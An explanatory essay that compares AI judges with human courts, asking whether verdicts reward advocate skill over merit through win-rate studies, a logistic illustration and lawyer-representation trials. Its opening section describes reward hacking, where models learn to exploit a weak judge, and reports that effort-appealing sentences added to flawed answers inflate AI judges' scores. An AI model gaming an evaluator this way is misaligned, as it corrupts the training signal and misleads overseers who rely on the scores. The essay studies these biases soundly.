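# Do AI judges reward the more skilled arguer?

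## What would it mean for a judge to reward skill over merit?

An AI judge is a language model (a program that reads and writes text) used to decide between positions or score someone's work. Most AI judges evaluate the output of other models. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, describe the two usual formats: the judge either scores a single answer against some criteria or picks the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use the results to rank models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), since paying people to read thousands of long answers is slow and expensive. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The phrase also covers using a model to label text no model wrote, a task that *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages*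 (2026) lists separately as annotation.

An AI judge's verdicts can also feed back into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. When an AI judge sets the reward, this is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A judge's mistakes do more harm here than on a leaderboard, because the model can learn to repeat whatever the judge wrongly rewarded. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI judge to compute rewards on factual questions, and warns that a weaker judge may pass very long wrong answers as correct. Training would then favour length over truth. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

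Two other settings are more like a courtroom. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, usually one less capable than they are. In adjudication, an AI decides a dispute or drafts the decision. The American Arbitration Association, a large US provider of private dispute resolution, already has an AI arbitrator.

### Open to argument, but not ruled by the advocate

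Some people and some models are better than others at persuading a judge, but a good judge should still be open to persuasion by them. Suttle and Lillis (2026) write in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge making legal decisions "must be persuadable, but not unduly so".

The first half of that phrase rests on an old procedural principle, *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Lawyers today mostly treat it as a matter of fairness, in that each party has a right to put its case. In its classical form, the principle was also about accuracy, since a judge who has heard everybody is more likely to get the answer right. On either view, a hearing that cannot change the outcome is worthless. The second half of the phrase reflects the judge's role. A legal system appoints people whose own judgment it trusts, and a judge who sides with whoever spoke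 last or best is not exercising that judgment.

A judge's persuadability is how much the judge's verdicts change with the identity or quality of the advocate when the case stays the same. Suttle and Lillis do not claim that there is a correct amount of it. They call how much is too much a political question, which depends partly on how a justice system ought to treat people who argue badly. That seems right, but what persuades the judge also matters.

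Suppose a tenant and a landlord disagree about a deposit because of a burn on the kitchen worktop. The tenant's friend reads the move-in inventory and points out that it already mentions the burn. This is informative skill, because it gives the judge a relevant fact that it would otherwise have missed. Now suppose instead that the landlord's agent rewrites the landlord's complaint in numbered paragraphs and an authoritative tone, but adds no new fact or reason. If this improves the landlord's chances, the agent has presentational skill. Suttle and Lillis separate the two mechanisms in much the same way. An advocate may raise a point that the opponent missed, which plausibly improves the decision, or may make the same point more convincingly, which gives the judge no further basis for its decision. Only rewarding presentational skill is plainly a fault in a judge.

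The line is less clear than the example suggests because it depends partly on the judge. Clear structure may help a weak judge grasp a point it would have missed in a muddled letter, so the clarity is informative for that judge. A stronger judge would have understood the muddled letter anyway and gains nothing from the clarity. Informative skill also doesn't always lead to the right result. If only one side has a friend who reads inventories, a judge can weigh everything presented correctly and still find for the weaker case. That error stems from unequal access to good advocacy, although a judge that looked for the missing points would reduce it.

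### An illustrative model

A small formula makes the question more precise. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of how any court or any AI judge behaves:

P(A wins) = s(a × merit difference + b × skill difference)

Merit is whatever the verdict should depend on, which is the correct answer where there is one and otherwise the facts and the applicable standard. The merit and skill differences are each A's value minus the opponent's. The number *a* measures how strongly the verdict depends on merit, and *b* measures how strongly it depends on skill. The logistic function s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any total into a probability. A total of zero becomes 50%, large positive totals approach 100%, and large negative totals approach 0%.

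Suppose a = 2, b = 1, and A's case is weaker by 0.5. Against an equally skilled opponent, the total is 2 × (−0.5) = −1, and A wins about 27% of the time. With a skill lead of 1.5, the total rises to 0.5, and A wins about 62% of the time despite having the worse case. To break even, A needs a skill lead equal to the merit deficit multiplied by a/b. That lead is 1 here, but it would be 4 if b were 0.25.

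The curve also implies that skill matters most in close cases. If A's case is weaker by 2 instead of 0.5, the same skill lead of 1.5 raises A's chances only from about 2% to about 8%. So an experiment that uses hard, evenly balanced cases will show larger effects of skill than one using ordinary cases, even with the same judge.

As it stands, *b* combines informative and presentational skill, so a positive value does not by itself show that the judge is at fault. To show that, one would have to separate the two parts and find that the presentational part is above zero. A value of zero does not show that the judge is good, either. If *a* and *b* are both zero, the judge picks winners at random, which makes it useless even though the advocates' skill cannot sway it.

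Economists studied this idea well before AI judges were a concern. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed a "Litigation Success Function" in which success in a lawsuit depends on the true degree of fault and the effort each side invests. They count an outcome as just when the plaintiff's relative success equals the defendant's fault. In their analysis, whether litigation achieves this depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault, which is close to the ratio of *b* to *a*. Their model also lets the parties choose how much effort to invest. The formula above omits that choice, and this matters because people who expect skill to help them win will acquire more of it.

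### Why a raw win rate does not measure *b*

Suppose an advocate wins 73% of the time. With a = 2 and b = 1, a skill lead of 1 in evenly matched cases would produce that win rate. So would a judge with a = 2 and b = 0, if the advocate's cases were each stronger by 0.5. When one group wins more because it gets stronger cases more often, the difference is a selection effect, which is the main reason to distrust simple comparisons of who wins.

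Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) encountered the problem in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, their study of a Harvard student legal clinic that helped people appeal over unemployment benefits. A lottery decided who got an offer of help, but some of those who lost found a lawyer elsewhere. Greiner and Pattanayak call these people "Go-Getters" and the rest "Regulars". They guess that the energy, articulateness and persistence needed to find a lawyer after a refusal also help people find documents and willing witnesses, and so win their appeals. Anyone who compares people with lawyers to people without them is then partly comparing Go-Getters with Regulars.

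The clinic's figures fit this suspicion. Among claimants who had contacted it and received no offer, those bringing an appeal won 65% of the time, compared with 47% for claimants bringing appeals across Massachusetts. The comparison is loose, since some of the 65% group had found other lawyers and the statewide figure covers other offices and other kinds of dispute. Still, it suggests that people who contact the clinic already have better prospects. Statistical adjustment can't easily correct for this, because nobody knows what to measure as a proxy for persistence. Education seemed a possible proxy but predicted little. Greiner and Pattanayak conclude that almost none of the earlier research on the effect of lawyers should be believed, and that for now only randomised trials can give credible numbers.

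Selection can hide an effect as well as create one. Philadelphia courts assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to public defenders, and the rest to private lawyers appointed by judges. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, used this rotation and found that the public defenders cut their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%. When they used the methods of earlier studies, which had no random assignment, the estimated effects were far smaller. So we can't assume that a raw gap in outcomes overstates the lawyer's effect.

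Comparisons between AI models have the same weakness. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) fitted those votes with a formula related to the one above, a logistic curve with one strength for each model and terms for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Length had the largest effect of the style factors. When the style terms were included, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The voters were human, but the same method can be used for AI judges and has the same limit, which Li and colleagues acknowledge. Working through the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, so a correction for length can also remove some of the merit. Arena, the organisation behind the website, gave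 a similar warning about a later correction for positive tone.

### Three ways to estimate *b*

One remedy is to assign advocates to sides at random. Over many cases, every advocate then gets the same mix of strong and weak positions, and each would win about half the time if the choice of advocate made no difference. Any reliable departure from half is an effect of the advocate. In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) studied felony cases from the public defender's office in Las Vegas because they were randomly assigned. The way lawyers and clients are usually paired makes it very hard to separate a lawyer's ability from case selection. Suttle and Lillis apply the same logic with language models as both advocates and judges.

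Random assignment doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it works for legal questions on which experts disagree. But it measures informative and presentational skill together, and it doesn't show whether the verdicts got better or worse. The result also depends on which advocates are compared, since two equally good ones will split their cases evenly however impressionable the judge is. Suttle and Lillis point out that an even split can also mean either that the judge holds firm views of its own or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and is choosing more or less at random. Distinguishing between these two explanations takes further tests, such as swapping the order of the arguments.

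Another approach keeps an answer's substance fixed and changes only its presentation. Ye and colleagues have a second language model rewrite an answer, for instance by padding it or adding an invented book citation, and compare the judge's verdicts before and after. The rewrite must preserve the answer's correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning, but change enough to reveal any bias. They also rerun the judge on the unaltered answers, because an AI judge may change its verdict on identical text, and that noise could otherwise be mistaken for bias.

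Fixed-answer experiments give the clearest evidence of the plain fault, because merit stays constant by design. But this holds only if the change adds nothing relevant. An invented citation clearly adds nothing, but an explanation is a harder case because a judge ought to consider reasons. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI judges that look at images as well as text. With the image, question and answer all fixed, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did. A judge that ignored explanations would avoid this problem but do its job worse. The study therefore separates two changes that an average shift can hide. The judge may become more willing to accept answers in general, or it may become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the more serious failure. Fixed-answer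 experiments are also limited because the researchers choose the trick. They learn what can sway a judge, but much less about how far real advocates differ in their use of it.

The remaining approach compares verdicts with a known correct answer. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had AI judges choose between two answers to each question, without seeing the solution. The questions came from five benchmarks, and the judges' choices were used to rank the models that wrote the answers. On four of the benchmarks, the ranking agreed closely with the models' true accuracy, with a rank correlation above 0.9 (1 would be perfect agreement). Correcting for style and for judges' preference for models from their own family made little difference.

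The same study included a fixed-answer experiment on a common blemish, needless repetition after the final answer. When both answers were right or both were wrong, adding the repetition to one of them cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When one was right and the other wrong, the repetition had no clear effect. Correctness decided the result unless the answers tied on it, in which case presentation did, which is roughly what the illustrative formula gives when *a* is large. But such ties made up almost 60% of the comparisons.

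This is good news about AI evaluators, but agreement with the truth shows only that *a* is substantial, not that *b* is zero. More accurate models also tended to repeat themselves less, so a judge that partly followed tidiness would still have ranked them well. Tidiness and accuracy might no longer go together once somebody trains a model to win comparisons, which Remeli and Hardt did not test. Errors in both directions also cancel over thousands of comparisons, so a ranking can be right while many single verdicts are wrong, including the only one that matters to a party with one case. The method also cannot check verdicts where no answer key exists, as in a legal question that divides appeal judges.

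### When an effect is systematic

AI judges systematically reward the more skilled arguer only if the effect recurs across judges and tasks. If it appeared in only one judge, replacing that model would fix it, and if it appeared in only one task, such as marking mathematics, it might be specific to that task. The more skilled advocate must also keep the advantage whichever side they argue and whether they go first or second. Otherwise, if a judge favours landlords or whichever argument it reads first, an advocate who always represents landlords or always goes first will look skilled without being so.

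Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, give an idea of what recurrence looks like. They added persuasive sentences to flawed solutions of maths problems and counted how often the average score went up, over four AI judges and six benchmarks, or 24 combinations. Sentences that mentioned the writer's effort and trusted the judge to reflect it raised the score in 23 of them. Appeals to pity did so in only 7. A sentence with no influence at all should raise the score in about half the combinations by luck, so the appeal to effort has a systematic effect in this setting and the appeal to pity, if anything, backfired. (The 24 results are not fully independent, because the same judges and solutions recur in them, but 23 is a long way from 12.)

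Where the appeal to effort worked, it raised scores by 2.3% on average, roughly a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 5. An increase that small would seldom make a very poor answer win, but it could decide between two answers of nearly equal quality. A model that trains on thousands of verdicts from the same judge also has many chances to learn that the appeal raises its scores.

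## How much does having a lawyer change who wins in court?

In human courts, a lawyer often faces someone who has no lawyer, known as a pro se litigant. New York City's Housing Court, where landlords go to evict tenants, is an extreme case. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) cites an estimate that 98% of landlords there had a lawyer, compared with 12% of tenants. If advocacy influences human judges, it should affect who wins cases like these.

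In *The Impact of Counsel*, Sandefur (2010) pooled 12 American studies covering 72,337 decided cases, including tax appeals, welfare hearings, evictions, asylum claims and small claims. People with lawyers did better in every study, but the size of the advantage varied widely. The odds ratios, which compare the odds of winning (wins divided by losses) with and without a lawyer, ranged from 1.19 to 13.79. If people without lawyers win 20% of the time, a ratio of 1.19 would mean that people with lawyers win about 23% of the time, and a ratio of 13.79 would mean that they win about 78%.

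A later review, Sandefur (2015), in *Elements of Professional Expertise*, covers 17 studies and about 18,000 cases. The studies differed so much in design that Sandefur used nonparametric bounding, which gives a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. She still described the potential effect of lawyers as "spectacular" compared with what people manage alone. Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski (2016), in *Do Lawyers Matter*, found better outcomes with lawyers in housing, government benefits, family law, employment, small claims, tax, bankruptcy and torts (claims for injuries and similar wrongs). They found the benefit unclear in juvenile court and perhaps also in government benefits claims, even though they list those claims among the areas with better outcomes.

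Almost none of these studies assigned lawyers at random, so the gaps reflect both what lawyers do and differences in which people and cases get lawyers, as Sandefur acknowledges. About nine in ten of the cases in the 2010 review were also asylum claims, all from two studies, and larger studies counted for more in the averages. Sandefur's finding that people with lawyers were on average 6.5 times more likely to win in trial courts therefore mostly describes asylum cases.

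### A lottery in the Manhattan courthouse

Of the 12 studies in the 2010 review, only the New York trial by Seron and colleagues assigned lawyers by lottery. From September 1993 to June 1994, a paralegal approached tenants standing in line at the Manhattan court to answer claims for unpaid rent. Tenants poor enough for legal aid met a lawyer, who then collected a numbered envelope from a research assistant. The envelope contained an instruction either to proceed or to treat the tenant as a control. Control tenants returned to their place in line. Each group had 134 tenants, and the same three judges heard both groups' cases without knowing which cases were in the study.

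The court entered judgment against 32% of the tenants who were offered a lawyer and 52% of the control group. Some of the benefit may have come from turning up, since 16% of the tenants offered a lawyer defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 28% of the control group.

Seron and colleagues describe the effect of lawyers as "independent of the merits of the case". This means that the lottery gave both groups a similar mix of strong and weak cases, not that lawyers won cases their clients deserved to lose. The legal aid lawyers who ran the project told the researchers that they mostly worked out what rent the tenant really owed, pursued welfare payments that the agency had failed to issue or had sent to the wrong landlord, and got rent reductions where the landlord had neglected repairs. Much of this is informative skill, because a judge who never hears about a missing welfare payment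 has the facts wrong. However, the lawyers were describing their own project, and nobody checked their account against the case files.

### An offer of a lawyer is not a lawyer

The lottery in Manhattan decided who got an offer. Only 56% of the offered tenants ended up with a lawyer, because the project had first planned to give simpler cases only advice or a paralegal's help, and then dropped that plan and delivered its services inconsistently. Meanwhile 4% of the control group found a lawyer on their own. The 20-point gap in judgments is therefore the effect of being in the group that received offers. The effect of actually having a lawyer should be larger, since for many tenants the offer changed little or nothing. The usual correction is:

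effect of having a lawyer = effect of the offer ÷ difference in the share who had a lawyer

With the figures above, that is 20 points divided by 0.52, or about 38 points. Seron and colleagues used a version of this method but report a smaller gap of 29 points, with judgments against 22% of represented tenants and 51% of unrepresented ones. Rounding can't explain the difference, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates are large. The correction also assumes that the offer helped only the people who got a lawyer. If some of the other 44% received useful advice, the estimate wrongly includes that benefit in the effect of representation.

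Other features of the trial raise or lower the estimate. The project chose tenants it expected a lawyer to help, which would make the effect larger than in an ordinary set of cases. But the court assigned judges known for fairness and for guiding people without lawyers, which left a lawyer less to add. Most of the volunteers also came from corporate firms and knew little housing law, although experienced legal aid lawyers supervised them closely.

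In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak report that an offer of help from the Harvard clinic had no statistically significant effect on whether people won their unemployment appeals, but it delayed the proceedings by about two weeks. The agency had wrongly refused roughly a third of the clinic's clients, who would eventually have won, so for many of them the offer probably meant a longer wait for their money. In purely financial terms, the clinic's clients may have been better off without the offer.

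This does not show that lawyers make no difference in unemployment appeals. The "Go-Getters" found a lawyer without the clinic, which shrinks the effect of an offer even if lawyers are very useful. Greiner and Pattanayak could reach no firm conclusion about how actually having a lawyer affects the chance of winning, and they rule out only a large benefit from the offer. They also suggest explanations other than bad lawyering: the clinic may have attracted unusually capable clients, the hearings may have been easy to handle without a lawyer, or the issues may have been simple.

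### Why two nearby eviction trials disagree

Greiner and Pattanayak went on to run two eviction trials in Massachusetts with Jonathan Hennessy, and the results differed. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) studied tenants in a District Court. About two thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of those not offered it. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) studied 184 people whose cases went mostly to a specialist Housing Court. In that trial, the offer of full representation made no detectable difference to who kept their home, to the money involved or to any other outcome.

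One likely reason is that the comparison group also got legal help. In the Housing Court trial, people who were not offered full representation could still use a "lawyer for the day", who represented them in hallway negotiations and mediation but did not file motions or speak for them in court. Everyone had also received earlier help, usually at a clinic where they could fill in forms to answer the claim and request information from the landlord. People offered full representation received about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time on average, compared with an estimated 1.7 hours for the others. If most of the benefit comes from the first two hours, another ten may add too little for a trial of this size to detect.

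The Housing Court also gave lawyers few chances to persuade a judge. Of the 137 disputes that reached litigation, only seven had an evidentiary hearing, and the average case had 0.24 contested rulings. Nearly every case ended in an agreement. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* explains that a housing specialist tended to lead the mediation session forcefully, and that judges encouraged the parties to settle. That may have left lawyers little room to change the result.

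The clients and the lawyers' methods also differed. In slides from *Randomized Evaluation*, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy note that the District Court provider sought out and screened tenants. In the Housing Court trial, tenants had to contact the provider themselves, and it didn't screen them. Those who made contact may have been people who cope well alone. The slides also describe the District Court lawyers as "aggressive, confrontational, scary" and the Housing Court lawyers as deal-brokers.

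The two small trials differed in so many ways that nobody can say for certain which difference mattered. But an older pair of experiments supports the idea that a lawyer's effect depends partly on the court. Greiner and colleagues describe a study published in 1972 in which Stapleton and Teitelbaum randomly offered lawyers to young people facing delinquency proceedings in two courts. The offer cut delinquency findings from 56% to 40% in one court but had no discernible effect in the other. Stapleton and Teitelbaum attributed the difference to the second court's informal procedure and dominant judges, who discouraged lawyers from asserting rights such as the right against self-incrimination. The contrast may also help explain why Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski found the benefit of lawyers unclear in juvenile court.

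Later evidence from New York suggests that the Manhattan result holds beyond a small project with carefully chosen judges. The city began to offer free lawyers to low-income tenants on a much larger scale, and Cassidy and Currie's *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court* uses the programme's gradual introduction to estimate its effects from 2016 to 2019. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose the right to their homes, and the court ordered them to pay less. These estimates rest on stronger assumptions than those of a randomised trial, because the city did not assign lawyers by lottery.

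On this evidence, the effect of having a lawyer depends on how much a person could have done alone and on what the court allows a lawyer to do. There is therefore no fixed measure of a human judge's sensitivity to lawyers to compare with an AI judge's. A study can find no effect because the judge resists good advocacy, because the judge already gives everyone enough help, or because hardly any cases reach a judge's decision.

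### Procedure, pressure and silence

These win rates don't show whether lawyers win by arguing well. Sandefur's 2015 review separates lawyers' substantive expertise, which is knowledge of the law and its procedures, from their relational expertise, which is knowing how to deal with the people who carry out a court's work. Deep knowledge of legal doctrine explained little of the difference lawyers make. In an interview for the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Attorneys in civil courts make bigger impact working the system* (2015), Sandefur said that lawyers help mainly because they know how to move the paperwork, which office to visit and when, and how to phrase things in "the magic words that law understands". Specialised advocates who were not lawyers did somewhat worse than lawyers on average, but that gap was much smaller than the gap between lawyers and people who represented themselves.

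This would be consistent with Sandefur's earlier review, which found larger gaps in fields with more complex procedure, if lawyers help most with tasks that are routine for them but confusing to everyone else. In welfare hearings, which had the simplest procedures in the review, people with lawyers were only 40% more likely to win. But the 2010 ratings came from Chicago lawyers judging their own work, and even the "complex" fields in the review were only about average by their standards.

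Some of this help is hard to classify as either informative or presentational skill. A tenant may have a valid defence that the court overlooks because the tenant used the wrong phrase. A lawyer who supplies the right phrase tells the court nothing new about the dispute, but gets the defence considered. The fault then lies mainly with the court for not recognising a good point in ordinary language. A more attentive judge would remove much of the lawyer's advantage without becoming less open to argument.

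Lawyers can also make a court follow its own rules. Sandefur told the University of Illinois News Bureau that busy eviction and immigration courts often become "lawless", meaning they stop following their own procedures and rules of evidence. When a lawyer appears for the weaker party, the people in the room start to consider whether they should apply the law. In the illustrative formula from the previous section, the lawyer would raise *a*, the weight on merit, as well as adding skill to one side. A party with a good case would win more often because the court was examining cases properly.

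There is a less comfortable explanation for the same effect. Sida Liu (2016), reviewing Sandefur's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that a lawyer's presence can serve as an endorsement. Poor clients often arrive in court under suspicion of being delinquent or work-shy, and a judge may take them more seriously if a familiar, trusted lawyer stands beside them. This is persuadability in a plain form, but it isn't always irrational. If lawyers turn away hopeless cases, then the fact that a lawyer accepted this one tells the judge something about its merit. (The advantage of appearing often before the same court is the subject of the next section.)

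Lawyers also decide what the judge does not hear. *Lawyers, Power, and Strategic Expertise* (Shanahan, Carpenter and Mark, 2016) examined 1,700 unemployment insurance appeals in Washington, DC. Employers had representation twice as often as claimants but gained less from it. In a review of the study for Jotwell, Jessica Steinberg (2016) reports that represented claimants won benefits at three times the rate of unrepresented ones. This result differs strikingly from that of the Harvard trial, which concerned the same kind of dispute. The Washington study did not assign representation by lottery, so selection may explain some of the gap between its represented and unrepresented claimants, but the two studies also involved different tribunals and clients.

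Its most surprising result is that represented claimants who used certain evidentiary procedures did worse than represented claimants who didn't. According to Steinberg's review, lawyers who presented evidence for the claimant fared worse than those who held back documents and told their clients to stay silent. Shanahan and colleagues explain this with "strategic expertise", the ability to combine formal training with an understanding of the particular situation. For example, an experienced advocate may know that offering more proof than necessary can make a case look doubtful.

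However, presenting evidence may be a sign of a weak case rather than a cause of losing. A lawyer with a strong case may see no reason to put the client through questioning, while a lawyer with a weak case has to try something. Comparing cases in which lawyers chose whether to present evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

If silence does win cases, presentational skill involves more than polish. An advocate who keeps a damaging but relevant fact from the judge improves the client's chances without needing to be eloquent, because the judge has less to go on. A judge who wanted to resist this skill would have to ask questions, since scepticism about style would not reveal the missing fact.

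The evidence is thinnest on arguing well in the ordinary sense. Research on representation mostly compares having an advocate with having none, so it can't separate the effect of a persuasive speech from that of a correctly completed form. The seven evidentiary hearings in the Massachusetts Housing Court suggest that there were few occasions for speeches. In the Washington study, many "represented" employers had no representative at the hearing itself, and Steinberg's review reports that employers nearly tripled their chances when they had one there. The difference suggests that help behind the scenes, such as drafting documents, may not achieve much by itself. A representative at the hearing can answer an unexpected question or challenge a witness, but can also just make a better impression.

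### Better documents without a lawyer

Chatbots now give almost everyone something like that drafting help. A person with an internet connection can produce a fluent legal complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, without learning any of a lawyer's other skills. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, looked for the effects in more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners.

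The pro se share of these cases stayed around 11% from 2005 to 2022, then rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. Pro se filings rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work of filing is writing a clear account of what happened. Specialist areas such as patent law changed little.

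To check whether AI contributed to this, Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022. The share rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Many of these complaints were written by lawyers, and the archive they came from underrepresents people without lawyers. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share for their complaints is higher than these figures.

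Outcomes changed much less. The table gives Shah and Levy's approximate figures for pro se cases that ended within 180 days of filing.

| Outcome for the pro se party | Before capable chatbots | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by the judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | 20% | 23% |
| Clear loss | 19% | 13% |
| Clear win | under 1% | under 1% |

If dismissals count as defeats, the share of defeats fell only from 79% to 76%. Shah and Levy had expected cheaper filing to attract weaker cases and worsen the results, but they found little sign of that either.

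The simplest reading is that polished text alone does not win many federal cases. That would fit Sandefur's account, in which much of lawyers' advantage comes from getting a case through the procedure and dealing with the people involved. Federal judges also have to read pro se filings charitably, so clumsy writing may have hurt these litigants less than one might expect, and better writing would then help them less. But AI drafting could still have a substantial benefit that the figures don't show, mainly because the people who file have changed.

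The overall settlement rate could be the same whether or not AI drafting helps pro se litigants, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 56 of every 100 current pro se litigants would have filed even without AI and 44 are newcomers, which roughly matches the growth in filings by 2025. If AI drafting raised the settlement rate of the 56 from 20% to 30%, while the newcomers had weaker claims and settled 14% of the time, the overall rate would be 23%. It would also be 23% if AI did nothing for the 56, who still settled 20% of the time, and the newcomers settled 27% of the time. Newcomers might settle that often if many of them had good claims and would once have hired a lawyer.

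Shah and Levy also did not compare the outcomes of AI-written complaints with those of other complaints. If only a fifth of pro se litigants used AI, a 10-point rise in their win rate would raise the pro se average by 2 points. Their opponents can use AI too. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of entries on the court's record in the first 180 days had risen by 38% per pro se case and by 23% per case with lawyers. If both sides write better, the difference in skill may stay the same, and an unchanged win rate would be weak evidence of how much judges respond to good writing.

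These figures exclude cases that last more than 180 days, so they may miss some complaints good enough to survive an early request for dismissal. The effect missed is probably not very large, since the share of pro se cases that end within 180 days has stayed within its earlier range. The court data also record only that the parties settled, not whether the settlement was generous or nearly worthless.

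Shah and Levy do not claim to have measured a causal effect. Everyone gained access to the chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without access to compare against. A lottery like the one in the Manhattan courthouse could create a comparison group if it offered some litigants help with drafting and nothing else.

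## Do repeat players win because they argue better?

A large landlord may be in Housing Court every week, while a tenant may go there once in a lifetime. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, a 1974 essay on American courts, Galanter called parties like the landlord repeat players and parties like the tenant one-shotters. The ideal repeat player has been to court before, expects to return, has little at stake in any one case and has the resources to plan for the long run. Insurers, tax authorities and finance companies are examples. A one-shotter, such as an injured driver or a divorcing spouse, often has far more to lose.

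Most repeat players in America are larger and richer than most one-shotters, which makes it hard to tell whether they win because of their experience, their money or their arguments. Some repeat players are neither rich nor powerful. Galanter notes that a destitute alcoholic may be in court constantly and gain almost nothing from it.

### Galanter's nine advantages

Galanter gives nine reasons to expect repeat players to do better and presents them as conjectures. The table also marks which ones involve arguing to a judge, a distinction Galanter does not draw.

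| Advantage | How it works | Arguing to a judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The party writes the contract, asks for the deposit and keeps records | No |
| Expertise | It knows the field, has specialists at hand and spreads costs over many cases | Partly |
| Relations with officials | Clerks and other court staff know its representatives | No, but it may affect whom they believe |
| Bargaining reputation | Opponents take its threats seriously | No |
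| Playing the odds | It can risk losing some cases to gain more overall | No |
| Lobbying | It persuades lawmakers to change the rules | No |
| Litigating for rules | It fights cases likely to set a good precedent and settles the others | Partly |
| Spotting rules that matter | It can tell which rules will change what happens in practice | No |
| Enforcing rules | It can pay to have favourable rules applied | No |

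Macaulay's study of car manufacturers, which Galanter quotes, shows how repeat players can benefit from both argument and strategy. When dealers sued under the Good Faith Act, the manufacturers' lawyers could improve the same basic brief from case to case, while a dealer's lawyer usually started from scratch. The manufacturers could also settle the cases whose facts favoured the dealer and fight the rest. They could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000, because a good precedent would help them in later cases.

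Most of the nine advantages would remain even if no advocate could sway the judge. A landlord who wrote the lease and kept every receipt has a stronger case under the existing rules, and a company that lobbied for a new statute has changed the rules. In the illustrative formula, both increase the merit difference, however unfair the result may seem. Settling weak cases raises the win rate by leaving stronger ones for the judge. Only a small part of the theory is about *b*, the weight the judge gives to skill.

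### Who wins on appeal

Much of the testing has used appeals, where published opinions record the parties and the result. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) sampled 5,904 cases from 16 state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. The opinions rarely mentioned anyone's wealth, so the researchers ranked parties by type, assuming, for example, that companies are stronger than individuals and state governments are stronger than companies.

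These courts upheld the lower court's decision about 60% of the time. A party that mostly defends earlier victories will therefore look successful whatever its strength. To correct for this, Wheeler and colleagues calculated a net advantage:

net advantage = the party's success rate when it appeals − its opponents' success rate when they appeal against it

Stronger parties won 42.0% of their appeals against weaker ones, and weaker parties won 36.8% of theirs against stronger ones, a net advantage of 5.2 percentage points. The net advantage was larger for state and large-city governments, at 11.8 points over their opponents overall, and for landlords, at 19.2 points over tenants, though the landlord figure comes from fewer than 100 cases. In private disputes, the stronger side's advantage shrank from 6.3 points in 1870–1900 to 1.8 points in 1940–1970.

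Wheeler and colleagues thought greater ability in litigation was the main explanation. If the law or the judges favoured government and business, small-town governments and small businesses should have benefited too, but they did slightly worse than their opponents. This is a reasonable argument against bias, but it doesn't show that the stronger parties argued better, because ability in litigation includes choosing which cases to appeal.

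The gaps were much larger in the federal courts of appeals. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, by Songer, Sheehan and Haire, covers published decisions from 1925 to 1988. The federal government had a net advantage of 25.6 points and state and local governments had 15.6, while businesses were at −2.8 and individuals at −12.6. Against individuals, businesses had an advantage of only 6.3 points, compared with 34.5 for the federal government. The type of party still mattered after the researchers controlled for the judges' political party and for criminal appeals, many of which have little merit.

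The pattern doesn't hold in every court. Songer and colleagues cite a study of the US Supreme Court in which poor individuals had a net advantage over state governments, and one of the Philippine Supreme Court in which individuals did better than both governments and businesses.

Net advantage corrects for how often a party appeals, but not for which cases it chooses to appeal. Suppose a government agency loses 100 trials, and an appeal would have a 60% chance of success in 30 of them and a 20% chance in the other 70. If the agency appealed every case, it would win 32% of its appeals on average. If it appealed only the 30 stronger cases, it would win 60% on average, even if its briefs were no better.

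Governments do seem to be this selective. Galanter cites figures showing that the Solicitor General, who decides which cases the federal government takes to the Supreme Court, approved appeals in a tenth of the defeats that the government could have appealed. The government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

### Experience or power?

In *A Classic at 25*, Lempert (1999) argued that nobody had shown that repeat playing itself matters. The parties that researchers count as repeat players also tend to be rich and powerful, and governments have special standing in courts whose judges they help to appoint. To isolate the effect of experience, a study would have to compare equally powerful parties that had been to court different numbers of times. Most of the research compared strong parties with weak ones instead.

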